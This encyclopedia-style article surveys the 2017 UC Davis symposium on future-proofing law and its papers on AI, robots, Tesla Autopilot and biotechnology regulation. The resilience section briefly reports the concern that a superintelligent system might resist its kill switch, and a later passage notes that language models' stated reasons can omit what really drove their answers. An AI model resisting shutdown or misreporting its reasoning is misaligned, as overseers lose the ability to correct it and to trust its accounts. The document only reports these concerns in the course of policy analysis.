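# "Future-Proofing Law: From rDNA to Robots": the 2017 UC Davis Law Review symposium and its papers

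## The January 2017 meeting and the papers it produced

The *UC Davis Law Review* held the symposium "Future-Proofing Law: From rDNA to Robots" at the University of California, Davis, on 27 and 28 January 2017 to mark the journal's fiftieth volume. It was about how law should deal with fast-changing technologies, from gene editing to artificial intelligence (AI), and it produced twenty-one papers. Future-proofing law means designing legal rules and institutions so that they still work after the technology they govern has changed.

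Law students edit American law reviews, which publish much of the country's legal scholarship. Scholars submit most of the articles without being invited. For a symposium, the editors instead choose a theme, invite people to speak on it in public, and publish the speakers' papers. The papers from this symposium varied in ambition, from a fourteen-page essay on virtual reality to a study of online platforms about five times as long.

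The student editors Rachel Kane and Shree Sharma ran the event, with advice from Anupam Chander, a law professor at Davis. The Knight Foundation, which funds journalism and media work, was the main sponsor, and the technology law firm Fenwick & West also supported the event. In its announcement, *Future-Proofing Law: From rDNA to Robots*, the UC Davis Law Review promised "insight into the law for the next 50 years". Admission was free, and practising lawyers could earn continuing-education credit.

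Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then a justice of the Supreme Court of California, gave the first keynote, on AI in government agencies. Mark Lemley of Stanford Law School gave the second, on virtual reality. Ben Wizner of the American Civil Liberties Union, who was also legal counsel to the whistleblower Edward Snowden, gave a special lecture on state surveillance. The review published it as *Special Lecture* (2017).

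The "rDNA" in the title is recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different sources. Chander's introduction to the papers doesn't explain the choice, but rDNA is the standard example of a technology that people made rules for before it had done any known harm. Biologists paused some experiments in 1974 and met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to agree on precautions. In 1976, the National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for the research it funded. Rules tied to federal funding don't cover people who do biology without it, such as the amateurs Lisa Ikemoto (2017) wrote about in *DIY Bio*.

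### Regulate first, or wait

Chander's *Future-Proofing Law* (2017) opens with a 2016 dispute over the government's role in the Internet of Things, the growing number of everyday objects with sensors and a network connection. When the US Department of Commerce asked for comments on that role, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, wanted companies to be legally required to adopt privacy-enhancing technologies and forbidden to track, profile or monitor users, while IBM's advice was "Wait and see."

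The privacy advocates' position is close to the precautionary principle, the view that regulators should act against a plausible serious harm before anyone has proven it. IBM's position is the wait-and-see approach, in which regulators learn from experience with a technology before they intervene. Chander asked the symposium which of these approaches lawmakers should follow, or whether they should use cost-benefit analysis or some other principle.

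Each side relies on an assumption that the other can attack. Chander, borrowing from the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, says that those who favor waiting assume someone will be able to solve most problems later. That is plausible for a clumsy product but much less so for an irreversible harm. Those who favor precaution assume that regulators can foresee a danger well enough to write a sensible rule against it. Jane Bambauer, one of the speakers, called predicting the future "a surefire way to embarrass oneself", and Chander largely agrees. He expects policymakers to misjudge both which technologies will arrive and how people will use them.

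Cost-benefit analysis doesn't obviously settle the matter either. Cuéllar pointed out in his keynote that people often disagree about what a government should maximise. Companies don't always want regulators to wait. Chander writes that innovators like to ask forgiveness instead of permission, but also see uses for regulation, which can reassure the public or hold back a competitor.

His account of Tesla shows how waiting can turn out. In 2015 Tesla released Autopilot, a $2,500 download that let a car steer within its lane, change lanes when the driver tapped the turn signal, and manage its own speed. Federal law required no prior approval, and the release surprised regulators. In May 2016 a driver in Florida died when his Tesla crashed at 74 miles an hour. He used the automated steering and cruise control for about 37.5 of the trip's 41 minutes, and for roughly 37 of those minutes the car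 did not detect his hands on the wheel.

Regulators then studied the record, as the wait-and-see approach requires. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration found that crash rates had fallen forty percent after Tesla installed Autosteer, the lane-keeping system. Chander gives several reasons to doubt this finding. The agency compared cars by whether they had the software, without knowing whether drivers used it. Other improvements, such as better emergency braking, might explain the drop. The agency had not released its data despite requests, and insurers were reporting unusually frequent and costly claims for Teslas. These problems weaken the case for waiting, which depends on experience producing evidence that people can check, though they don't prove that Autosteer made driving more dangerous. Meanwhile, pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers had become part of the test without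 agreeing to it.

Chander declares for neither camp. He thinks both need to prepare, and he draws ten lessons for regulators from the symposium papers.

### From the programme to the printed volume

The UC Davis Law Review's *Schedule* lists seven panels, three on Friday and four on Saturday. Most of the listed speakers were law professors, and the commentators included several journalists. Chander wanted to bring health ethicists and internet lawyers together to prepare for "the day when robotics converges with biology".

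Friday's first panel was about machines doing the work of authors and doctors. Bambauer wrote about medical AI, and The Regulatory Review's *Doctors or Devices?* (2018) summarizes her paper as suggesting that regulators consider treating medical AI much like human professionals. Margot Kaminski's *Authorship, Disrupted* (2017) examined AI authors in copyright and free-speech law. In *Playing with the Data* (2017), David Lehr and Paul Ohm wanted lawyers to understand machine learning, in which a computer system improves at a task by finding patterns in data. An earlier law article, *Machine Learning and Law*, gives self-driving cars, automated translation and speech recognition as applications. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington completed the panel with a talk on AI policy.

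The second panel covered virtual and augmented reality. Molly Van Houweling discussed property law, and Mary Anne Franks discussed inequality in *The Desert of the Unreal*. The third panel covered synthetic biology (the design and alteration of living things) and new ways of having children.

Saturday began with talks on the internet. Mira Burri spoke about data in trade agreements, Julie Cohen about platform companies, and Laura DeNardis about connected physical objects, the subject of DeNardis and Raymond's *The Internet of Things as a Global Policy Frontier* (2017). A panel on discrimination paired Elizabeth Joh's talk on security robots with one on bias at work, which became Nancy Leong's *The Race-Neutral Workplace of the Future* (2017). Ikemoto, Henry Greely and Albert Lin then spoke on a panel on altered species, where Lin discussed genetically modified mosquitoes. In the last session,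 Gary Marchant spoke on risk, Chander on future-proofing, and Peter Lee on the politics of science, the theme of Lee's *Democratic Engagement and the Republic of Science* (2017). Jonathan Eisen, a biologist at Davis, collected tweets from the two days in *Storify of Future Proofing Law symposium at #UCDavis* (2017) and was struck by how many sessions touched on scholarly publishing.

The published papers often differed from the talks. Calo spoke on "The Road to HAL", named after the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and published the essay *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Calo, 2017), now the best known of the set. I. Glenn Cohen of Harvard spoke about mitochondrial replacement and making eggs and sperm in the laboratory. His paper, Cohen and Graver's *Cops, Docs, and Code* (2017), compares predictive policing with the use of big data in medicine. Greely had announced a talk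 on humanity's power to transform the biosphere, but he published *Neuroscience, Artificial Intelligence, CRISPR — and Dogs and Cats* (Greely, 2018), on who should be held responsible for things that act unpredictably.

Three of the meeting's speakers have no paper among the twenty-one that Chander introduces. Dan Burk spoke on copyright in DNA, Arti Rai on divided rights in synthetic biology, and Chinmayi Arun on strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for algorithms. Glenn Cohen, the only other member of Burk and Rai's synthetic biology panel, contributed a paper on a different subject, so the panel produced none on synthetic biology. The printed collection therefore focuses more on computing than the meeting did, and most of its biology comes from Lin and Ikemoto.

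Chander also expected all the papers to appear in the November and December 2017 issues, but Greely's essay came out in June 2018. Several of the titles he cites are drafts. For example, he calls Joh's paper "A Certain Dangerous Engine" in his introduction, but it has a plainer title in AELE's *Law Enforcement Use of Robots*, a reading list on police robots. The table gives final titles but omits the subtitles of the three longest. Issue 1 is November 2017, issue 2 is December 2017 and issue 5 is June 2018. For Bambauer and Van Houweling, the table gives the issue Chander announced.

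| Author | Final title | Issue | First page | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chander | Future-Proofing Law | 1 | 1 | Introduction; lessons for regulators |
| Cuéllar | A Simpler World? | 1 | 27 | AI in government |
| Lemley and Volokh | The Real Law of Virtual Reality | 1 | 51 | Legal harm in virtual worlds |
| Burri | The Governance of Data and Data Flows in Trade Agreements | 1 | 65 | Trade law and data |
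| Julie Cohen | Law for the Platform Economy | 1 | 133 | Platform companies |
| Lin | Mismatched Regulation: Genetically Modified Mosquitoes and the Coordinated Framework for Biotechnology | 1 | 205 | Rules for modified insects |
| Marchant and Stevens | Resilience: A New Tool in the Risk Governance Toolbox for Emerging Technologies | 1 | 233 | Preparing for failure |
| Wizner | Special Lecture: National Security and the Loaded Weapon | 2 | 369 | Surveillance |
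| Bambauer | Dr. Robot | 2 | – | Medical AI |
| Calo | Artificial Intelligence Policy: A Primer and Roadmap | 2 | 399 | AI policy |
| Cohen and Graver | Cops, Docs, and Code | 2 | 437 | Prediction in medicine and policing |
| DeNardis and Raymond | The Internet of Things as a Global Policy Frontier | 2 | 475 | Connected objects |
| Franks | The Desert of the Unreal: Inequality in Virtual and Augmented Reality | 2 | 499 | Inequality in virtual worlds |
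| Ikemoto | DIY Bio: Hacking Life in Biotech's Backyard | 2 | 539 | Amateur biology |
| Joh | Private Security Robots, Artificial Intelligence, and Deadly Force | 2 | 569 | Security robots |
| Kaminski | Authorship, Disrupted: AI Authors in Copyright and First Amendment Law | 2 | 589 | AI authorship |
| Lee | Democratic Engagement and the Republic of Science | 2 | 617 | Science and the public |
| Lehr and Ohm | Playing with the Data: What Legal Scholars Should Learn About Machine Learning | 2 | 653 | How machine learning works |
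| Leong | The Race-Neutral Workplace of the Future | 2 | 719 | Bias at work |
| Van Houweling | Tempting Trespass or Suggesting Sociability? Augmented Reality and the Right to Include | 2 | – | Property and augmented reality |
| Greely | Neuroscience, Artificial Intelligence, CRISPR — and Dogs and Cats | 5 | 2303 | Responsibility for unpredictable things |

### Virtual worlds, platforms, science and surveillance

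Virtual reality surrounds a user with a computer-made scene, usually through a headset. Lemley and his co-author Eugene Volokh, of UCLA, think it will force lawyers to say what harm a given law is meant to prevent. For example, if the law forbids indecent exposure because a naked stranger may be a physical threat, then exposure by a digital figure is harmless. If the law is meant to protect onlookers from what they see and feel, the harm also occurs in virtual reality, and the law on exposure in physical places may need rethinking too. Their longer article, *Law, Virtual Reality, and Augmented Reality*, also covers "virtual groping" and the use of strobe lights to provoke seizures in people with epilepsy. It describes a "Bangladesh problem", the difficulty of enforcing criminal law against an offender on the other side of the world.

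Augmented reality lays images over the user's surroundings. The phone game Pokémon Go, which places imaginary creatures at real locations, had drawn crowds of players in 2016, some of them onto private land. Property lawyers usually begin from the owner's right to keep people out. Van Houweling drew attention to owners who want to let visitors in and exercise a "right to include". She argued that courts should not let liability for "tempting trespass" discourage products that bring people together. The neighbour who wants the players gone is a harder case. A rule that is generous to game designers leaves him with more of the burden of unwanted visitors.

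Franks is less hopeful about the same technologies. She argues that virtual worlds tend to reproduce and enlarge the inequalities of the physical world unless people acknowledge and address them, though she grants that virtual reality could draw attention to the experiences of marginalised groups. She proposes "equality stress testing", in which designers would ask whether a product encourages consent or aggression, who can use it, who designed it, and whose interests it serves or neglects. Her proposal calls for precaution at the design stage, whereas Van Houweling mainly worries about law that deters useful products.

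Julie Cohen criticizes the companies that run online platforms, which she describes as skilled at regulatory arbitrage, or exploiting differences between legal systems to find the most favourable rules. She says they also present disputes over media or competition as technical problems for their own experts, so that regulators seem to have no role. When Microsoft's president proposed that technology companies act as a "trusted and neutral digital Switzerland", Cohen saw this as a bid for independence from regulation. If she is right, waiting to regulate gives companies time to entrench their own account of the problem, a drawback that defenders of waiting tend to leave out.

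Lee asks who should steer research itself. The phrase "republic of science" comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who used it for a scientific community that governs itself. Lee accepts that the federal government has legitimate claims on the research it pays for, but he would let scientists largely set their own agenda through their own norms and peer review. He also thinks scientists should not insulate themselves from the public, and wants them to explain their work and take in the public's views. These commitments conflict when the public wants something that peer reviewers would reject, and letting scientists "largely" set the agenda does not settle which side should prevail.

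In the lecture, Wizner disputes beliefs that support the modern security state, including the beliefs that we live in uniquely dangerous times and that citizens should defer to national security experts. The lecture's title seems to echo Justice Robert Jackson's dissent in *Korematsu v. United States*, the 1944 case in which the Supreme Court upheld the wartime removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Jackson warned that the principle behind the ruling would lie about "like a loaded weapon" for later officials to pick up. Chander takes the lecture as a practical warning that people who promote digital technologies should prepare for governments that try to turn those technologies into instruments of control.

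## How to write rules that outlast a technology

Most of the ten lessons in Chander's introduction are about judgement. He warns regulators that new technologies often worsen inequality and increase surveillance, that promoters exaggerate, and that buyers' choices don't always correct a bad product. He also warns that a company can develop something under one country's lax rules and export it to others. He wants regulators to understand what they regulate, plan for failure and learn from history.

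Lawmakers write rules for the technologies they know, and then someone invents something that the wording doesn't fit well. The invention may escape rules that ought to cover it, which is a regulatory gap, or it may fall under a ban that nobody meant for it. Even a motorised bicycle raises the problem, because whether it counts as a "bicycle" may depend on which rule a court is applying.

### Sidewalk robots and self-steering cars

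Some places had accidentally banned delivery robots because existing rules made it illegal to run a machine on the sidewalk. Starship Technologies, a robot company with its operations centred in Estonia, lobbied states and cities for permission. In 2017, five states passed similarly worded laws that kept the robots to sidewalks, crosswalks and similar paths, capped their speed at 10 miles an hour and required an operator to monitor them. Ohio and Florida also required $100,000 of liability insurance.

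The states set different weight limits for empty robots, and Chander thinks the limits show how legislators can favour one company over another. Starship's robot weighed about 40 pounds, and one Wisconsin legislator reportedly arrived at the state's limit by doubling that figure.

| State | Weight limit | Starship (about 40 lb) | Gita (70 lb) | Marble (over 80 lb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 50 lb | Allowed | Too heavy | Too heavy |
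| Florida, Idaho, Wisconsin | 80 lb | Allowed | Allowed | Too heavy |
| Ohio | 90 lb | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if 90 lb or less |

Chander writes that Marble's robots fell outside all these laws, but his figures don't establish that for Ohio, where it depends on how far over 80 pounds the robot was. Gita, a robot from the company behind Vespa scooters, was too heavy only for Virginia. His figures do support a weaker claim, that Starship could operate in all five states and each rival was too heavy for at least one. Weight is also a rough measure of danger. A limit on how hard a robot may hit a pedestrian would have addressed the harm more directly, and it wouldn't have depended on which company's robot a legislator had seen. By 2020 Pennsylvania was allowing robots of 550 pounds.

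Tesla's cars, by contrast, escaped California's restrictions on autonomous vehicles on public roads. The state's statute defined autonomous vehicles as those able to drive without a human's active control or monitoring. Tesla argued that its cars didn't qualify because Autopilot needed a human to monitor it. Uber made the same argument about its own test cars, but the state's Department of Motor Vehicles disagreed. Chander thinks Tesla's reading fits the statute's words, with the odd result that its cars went unregulated because they were less automated than some drivers assumed.

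Those mistaken drivers were a large part of the danger. On the trip that ended in the fatal Florida crash of May 2016, the Tesla gave its driver seven visual warnings, six of them followed by a sound, but rarely detected his hands on the wheel while the automated steering was on. California's definition depended on whether a car needed monitoring, not on whether the driver was actually monitoring it. In September 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board blamed the crash on a truck driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's overreliance on automation, and it faulted Tesla's design for letting him disengage for so long.

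Chander was right to doubt the reported 40 percent fall in Tesla's crash rates. He noted that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had attributed a 39 percent cut in reported crashes to collision warnings and automatic braking, without any self-steering. Quality Control Systems, a research firm, sued for the government's data and reported in 2019 that most of the cars lacked complete mileage records. Among the 5,714 cars that had them, the crash rate had risen by 59 percent. That doesn't show that Autosteer causes crashes, since the data still didn't record whether drivers were using it.

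A jury and a regulator have since ruled against Tesla on grounds that did not depend on calling its cars "autonomous". In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found the company one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million. That December, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had marketed Autopilot deceptively.

### Three drafting techniques

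Chander describes three ways to write a rule that can cover things its drafters never saw. One is to make the rule technology-neutral, by specifying a product's function or effect but not the technique, and then let judges interpret the words in light of later inventions. His example is a World Trade Organization (WTO) case. China had agreed to open part of its market for audiovisual products, but argued that this promise covered only physical distribution. In 2009 the WTO's highest tribunal, the Appellate Body, held that the terms were "sufficiently generic that what they apply to may change over time", so the promise also covered electronic distribution.

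Trade law also has an example of the other approach, the Information Technology Agreement of 1996, under which governments dropped their tariffs on a fixed list of products. Burri (2017), in *The Governance of Data and Data Flows in Trade Agreements*, traces the list to a 1989 classification. New devices and devices that combine several functions aren't added automatically. Governments fought over how to classify such products, and in a 2010 case a WTO panel kept to the narrow wording. The list wasn't expanded until 2015, when more than fifty members agreed to add 201 product lines, covering trade worth over $1.3 trillion a year. Burri still considers the agreement highly successful. Its eighty-two members account for more than 95 percent of world trade in these products, and customs officers can apply a list without deciding what a product is for.

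Function-based terms cause trouble when a product has more than one function. The European Union has promised open access for foreign "data processing services", and Burri explains that a search engine can count as one. But governments that want to keep their restrictions argue that such services are "audiovisual", a category in which almost no government has promised anything. The classification of services dates from 1991, so it can't settle the dispute, and no WTO panel had ruled on it when Burri wrote. Dynamic reading also needs a working tribunal, and the Appellate Body has lacked enough members to hear appeals since December 2019. By the time Burri (2021) appeared in *Data Flows and Global Trade Law*, governments had turned to trade deals among smaller groups of countries because the WTO was adapting slowly.

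A legislature can instead avoid having to predict new technologies by leaving the decision until after the event. American copyright law permits some uses of protected work without the owner's consent if they are "fair", and judges decide which ones after somebody sues. Chander credits fair use with letting companies launch products that no drafter had imagined. But a company may build a whole business before it learns whether the business is legal, and a small company or a small rights holder may not be able to afford a lawsuit to find out. Judges can also reach different conclusions. In 2025 one federal judge rejected a fair-use defence from a company that had trained a legal research tool on a competitor's text, while another accepted Anthropic's defence for training its models on books, though not for the pirated copies it had kept.

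The remaining technique is to try to cover future technology explicitly. In the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, Congress defined the internet by TCP/IP, the protocols that computers use to exchange data over it, and added "any predecessor or successor protocols". The extra words were easy to add, and they prevent a website from escaping the Act by adopting a newer protocol. But the drafters foresaw only one kind of change. DeNardis and Raymond argue that connected objects strain the usual picture of the internet as "a shared universal address space". A successor clause covers a new protocol for the same network of networks, but it is less clear whether the clause covers a toy that sends data over a private link.

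Very broad wording can also reintroduce accidental bans, because it covers things nobody has considered. Chander notes that copyright licences often use wording this broad, extending to "all media, throughout the universe".

### Mosquitoes, mushrooms and amateur biologists

A rule tied to one technique can fail as soon as someone invents another. In 2016 the US Department of Agriculture declined to regulate a white mushroom that scientists had altered to resist browning using CRISPR, a gene-editing tool. Brookings' *New biotech regulations require balance of safety and innovation* explains that the department had authority only over plants that developers engineered by using bacteria or viruses known to be plant pests to insert foreign DNA, the usual method in the 1980s and 1990s.

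Peck (2017), in *Re-Framing Biotechnology Regulation*, expected new techniques to escape regulation on a larger scale. She blamed the Coordinated Framework, the 1986 policy under which federal agencies regulate biotechnology mainly through existing statutes. She thought the government had patched it together hastily, and that it had failed to reassure the public and was unusable for small companies and publicly funded laboratories.

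Albert Lin's paper is about a product that existing rules did cover, but with the wrong criteria for review. The company Oxitec had modified a mosquito so that its offspring die before adulthood, and wanted to release the insects in Florida to fight the Zika virus. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had jurisdiction because of a 2008 decision. According to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Role of FDA Regulation in the Fight Against the Zika Virus*, the agency reasoned that modified DNA is intended to affect an animal's body, and so treated modified animals as "new animal drugs". Officials review an animal drug for whether it is safe and effective for the animal. But according to NC State's account of the policy scholar Jennifer Kuzma's work, the modified mosquito was meant to cause the demise of its own population, so it worked by harming the animals whose safety officials were supposed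 to review.

As Chander recounts from Lin's paper, Oxitec presented its planned release of mosquitoes in Florida as a trial of an "investigational" drug instead of seeking full approval. That category requires labelling and record-keeping but has no approval process. It is meant for laboratory work or clinical research, and releasing insects into the wild doesn't fit well under either. The FDA still had to review the environmental effects, and it found no significant impact in 2016, but local opposition kept the mosquitoes out. Oxitec had already run trials in the Cayman Islands, Panama, Malaysia and Brazil, and Chander worries that poorer countries may become testing grounds for companies from richer ones.

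In October 2017 the FDA handed authority over modified mosquitoes that work as pesticides to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). JD Supra's *FDA Guidance Addresses FDA and EPA Jurisdiction over Mosquito-Related Products* calls Oxitec's case a "jurisdictional quagmire" and says it undoubtedly prompted the change. Some people had argued that Oxitec's mosquito was a human drug because it was meant to prevent human disease. The EPA permitted field trials of a newer Oxitec mosquito in 2020, the company made its first releases in the Florida Keys in 2021, and the EPA extended the trials in 2022.

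The new arrangement classifies the insect by what people use it for, and pesticide reviewers at least expect a product to kill its target. But the handover covered only mosquitoes, so the FDA would still have been responsible for a gene drive in mice. Gene drives spread a chosen gene through a wild population and could significantly affect ecosystems, and Meghani and Kuzma (2017) asked whether the FDA was prepared for animals that carry them.

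Better definitions help less with the amateurs in Ikemoto's paper, who may escape the conditions on federal grants because they pay for their own experiments. Congress could write a rule that applied to the organism, whoever paid for it. That rule would cover the amateurs, but officials would still have to find the people working at home, and Ikemoto doubts that the existing agencies can easily do so.

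Greely would sort new things by how they behave. He begins with the old rule that owners are liable for what their dogs do but not for what their cats do, and asks why the law treats them differently. In Chander's summary, his answer depends on whether a person can perfectly predict or control the thing. This test works for both AI systems and gene-edited animals. But almost nothing is perfectly predictable or controllable, so a court would have to decide how much unpredictability is too much. The rule for cats is also hard to explain this way, since few owners would call a cat more controllable than a dog. The law is probably more lenient about cats partly because they do less damage.

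### Preparing for rules to fail

Marchant and Stevens (2017), in *Resilience*, assume that regulators will often fail to foresee the harm a technology causes, however well they draft their rules. They want governments to put less effort into prediction and more into resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover after a technology has failed. For an electricity company facing a storm, that means limiting how many homes lose power and quickly reconnecting those that do.

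Marchant and Stevens compare resilience with three older tools: risk analysis, precaution and liability. Risk analysis estimates a danger in advance and reduces it to an acceptable level. It suits a new chemical, which a laboratory can test, but it depends heavily on assumptions. Estimates of the risk from dioxins and furans have differed 1,600-fold on the same evidence. Marchant and Stevens complain that advocates of precaution seldom say how much evidence should trigger it or satisfy it, and usually ignore the harm of going without the technology. Liability makes those responsible pay after an injury. Resilience measures also take effect after the harm, but people prepare them beforehand, and the technology goes ahead in the meantime.

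Their list has fourteen measures. Eight are procedural:

- adaptive management, in which officials keep adjusting rules as they monitor results
- compulsory periodic reviews
- sunset clauses, which end a programme unless someone renews it
- compulsory planning for bad outcomes
- monitoring of products already on sale
- early approvals that depend on later evidence
- several governing bodies that can each act
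- emergency powers

California used periodic review for its electric-car mandate of 1990, which required zero-emission cars to make up two percent of large manufacturers' sales by 1998 and ten percent by 2003. The state reviewed the programme every two years and eventually relaxed it. Marchant and Stevens consider this an example of resilience. An environmentalist might object that carmakers could avoid the original targets by waiting for the state to relax them.

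The other six put money, powers or equipment in place: bonds or insurance, stricter rules that take effect automatically if harm appears, powers to recall a product, redundant safety systems, stockpiles and kill switches. Early rDNA researchers used a version of a kill switch when they worked with a strain of *E. coli* too disabled to survive outside the laboratory. Japan's nuclear industry apparently failed to stockpile robots for high-radiation areas because having them would suggest that an accident was possible. Marchant and Stevens make their best point about recall powers, which let a regulator approve a product sooner because it can still act later. The Department of Agriculture loses its authority over a modified crop once it approves the crop, which probably makes it too cautious about approving.

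All of this depends on noticing the harm, and the Tesla figures show how badly this can fail. Marchant and Stevens report a similar dispute over a European pilot of staged drug approvals. A German health institute complained that neither industry nor the regulator knew how to draw reliable conclusions from patients' later experience.

Irreversible harm is a harder problem, and they concede that precaution should govern experiments that make flu viruses more contagious. They put AI under resilience because in 2017 they judged its catastrophic risks to be "diffuse and distant". By their own test, someone who thinks an AI disaster could be near and irreversible should favor precaution for AI too. They admit that a superintelligent system might resist its kill switch, and point to research suggesting that a system uncertain about its goals would be less likely to disable the switch.

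### The case for fewer new rules

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, rejects the premise of the symposium, which he cites as an example of legal academics' enthusiasm for such meetings. He thinks the future needs protection from the law. General rules on injury, contract, due process and crime already exist, and he argues that judges can extend them to AI case by case, as they did with earlier inventions.

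He argues from history that people greet a new technology with wonder, then fear it, then legislate, and he finds this pattern in the printing press, magazines and elevators. He also argues that legislators can't gather the knowledge they would need to write detailed rules for a fast-moving field, and that the largest companies will shape whatever rules emerge. Procedure then makes those rules hard to update. He accepts some change but wants it to be "rare, modest, and general".

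Dickinson's argument bears more directly on judging after the fact than on the other two drafting techniques. His preference for abstract rules also fits function-based terms. The successor clause would not satisfy him, because Congress attached it to a statute about one technology. The robot laws support his worry about companies writing their own rules, and the Tesla decisions of 2025 show general law covering a product that a specific definition had left out, though they came nine years after the Florida crash. But Starship went to the legislatures because older, more general rules threatened to keep its robots off the sidewalk. A new statute may be the quickest way to remove an accidental ban.

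Marchant and Stevens agree with Dickinson that American agencies are slow to revise their rules. They note that many major rulemakings take six to eight years, and they would give agencies more freedom to change course. Dickinson would have agencies make fewer rules and leave more to the courts. Marchant and Stevens's example of carbon nanotubes is a hard case for his proposal. Someone whose lungs were damaged by inhaling nanotubes would have to show which of many manufacturers made them, with no studies of human populations to prove the cause. That person might also be suing decades later, when the company no longer exists.

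## The papers on algorithms and robots

Dickinson wants judges to settle disputes about AI case by case. To do so, they must first find out who acted and why, and several of the symposium papers explain why this is difficult when a computer did part of the work.

### Computer advice and human decisions

Courts often presume that officials have done their jobs properly. If a statute requires an official to decide something, judges are reluctant to ask whether she made the decision herself or just signed what her advisers gave her. Cuéllar (2017), in *A Simpler World?*, doubts that this deference will work when the adviser is a program. He thinks the line between "computer-assisted human choice and human-ratified computer choice" is very blurry. An official's signature doesn't show whether she thought about a risk score before agreeing with it or looked at nothing else.

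Under older cases, a company can be at fault for trusting computers too much or too little. In 1986 the Supreme Court of Georgia left a jury to decide whether a business had been negligent in relying solely on its computer. In 1983 an Arizona court had accepted a verdict against a trucking company over a death, because the company could quickly have set up a program to check its drivers' logbooks. Cuéllar worries that the law may encourage automation without anyone weighing the overall risk. He is firmest about the use of force, arguing that a person who relies entirely on a program to decide when to use it is "analytically indistinguishable from an autonomous weapon".

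People also give unreliable accounts of their own decisions, as Cuéllar admits, but institutions make officials give reasons that others can dispute. An agency that restricts a pesticide has to explain its decision in terms a court can follow, whatever the official privately thought. Cuéllar fears that fewer people will be able to take part in these disputes as agencies come to depend on neural networks, whose results their designers sometimes can't explain. Today's language models will give reasons on request, but researchers have found that those reasons can omit what actually led to the answer.

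Much of the keynote is about unintended effects. Cars made travel easier, but cities built around them discouraged walking. Cuéllar expects something similar inside organisations. Staff learn their work partly by making decisions, so an office that hands its decisions to a machine may gradually lose the knowledge it needs to notice the machine's mistakes or work without it. He suggests that police departments, schools and drug companies make explicit plans to protect this knowledge and avoid depending on a single AI technology.

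Cuéllar doubts that it is clear what a government should maximise, both because citizens disagree with each other and because each person's own preferences change. Someone may want one thing tonight and wish next year that they had chosen another. A programmer who tells a system to satisfy people's preferences has to choose which of these to count. He calls putting such ideas into an algorithm "the mother of all statutory drafting and interpretation problems".

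Cuéllar looks to food regulation for a precedent. Industrial processing fed more people at lower prices and reduced some dangers from bacteria, but it also allowed one failure to affect many people. Contaminated baby formula reportedly sickened 300,000 children in China. Governments responded with nutrition labels, safety audits, limits on additives, liability for careless producers and public awareness campaigns. For AI, he imagines disclosure of a system's subtle biases, regulation of security flaws that endanger strangers, and agencies able to step in when reliance on machines goes wrong.

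Food regulators have done better against contamination than against overeating. Inspectors can test meat for *E. coli*, but studies of calorie labels on menus have mostly found small effects on what people order. Cuéllar's most memorable example, an AI doll that learns a child's secrets and mixes play with marketing, looks more like the overeating problem. He admits the analogy has limits, since neural networks interact with people and with one another in ways that processed food does not.

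Cuéllar left the court in 2021 to lead the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill on the safety of advanced AI models and asked outside experts for advice. Cuéllar led the group with the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, again argued from precedent, citing the tobacco industry's concealment of health risks and early design choices that left the internet insecure. The keynote had touched on both industries. The group favoured more transparency, outside assessment of models, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents.

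That September Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers of advanced models to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. The law mainly addresses catastrophes, such as one that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people. It does little about the gradual loss of human skill that worried Cuéllar in 2017.

### Choices made before training

Legal scholars tend to write about the finished machine-learning model, which takes in facts about a person and produces a prediction. Lehr and Ohm call this the "running model", and they think scholars have neglected the choices people make while building it, a phase they call "playing with the data". They divide the whole process into eight steps:

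1. Problem definition. Developers turn a vague aim, such as finding dangerous defendants, into something they can measure and predict.
2. Data collection. They gather records of past cases, which may cover some groups of people better than others.
3. Data cleaning. They correct errors and decide what to do about missing entries. Dropping every incomplete record is easy, but it may remove people who move house often.
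4. Summary statistics review. They look at averages, ranges and odd values to see whether the data make sense.
5. Data partitioning. They set some cases aside, so that they can later test the model on cases it has not seen.
6. Model selection. They choose a type of algorithm, and may have to trade accuracy against how easily a person can follow its workings.
7. Model training. The algorithm finds patterns in the data, and the developers adjust it and test the results. They may also decide how much worse it is to miss a dangerous person than to flag a harmless one.
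8. Deployment. Someone uses the model on new people, and has to decide how to present its predictions and when to update it.

Developers go back and forth between these steps. If a test goes badly, they may clean the data again or try another algorithm. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of case studies, divides the process into fewer, broader stages, from managing data to putting the model into service, and reports that practitioners had trouble at every stage. This supports Lehr and Ohm's view that a lawyer who examines only the running model will miss much of what can go wrong.

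The first step can matter more than the mathematics. In an invented example, a county wants to identify the people most likely to commit a crime after release from jail and has last year's records for two neighbourhoods.

| Neighbourhood (invented) | People released | Rearrested within a year | Convicted of a new crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northside | 100 | 40 | 10 |
| Southside | 100 | 20 | 15 |

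Police patrol Northside heavily and make many arrests there that prosecutors later drop. If the county chooses to predict rearrest, people from Northside look twice as risky as people from Southside. If it chooses conviction, Southside looks worse, with a rate of 15 percent against Northside's 10. If the county has money to supervise only the neighbourhood with the higher rate, this choice decides which hundred people it flags, before anyone trains a model. Neither outcome measures crime itself, because convictions also depend on prosecutors, plea bargains and the quality of defence lawyers.

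A lawyer who asked only whether the county's model was accurate could miss all this, because a model might predict rearrest very well and still be a poor guide to who commits crimes.

The eight steps fit today's general-purpose models less neatly. A company trains such a model on a huge collection of text before anyone has chosen most of its tasks, then trains it further to give answers people prefer. A county might later ask it to read a prisoner's file and rate the risk. Problem definition now happens at least twice, in different organisations, and the second time it may be only a sentence typed by an official. If that sentence just says "risk", nobody has chosen between rearrest and conviction, and it may be impossible to tell which one the rating reflects.

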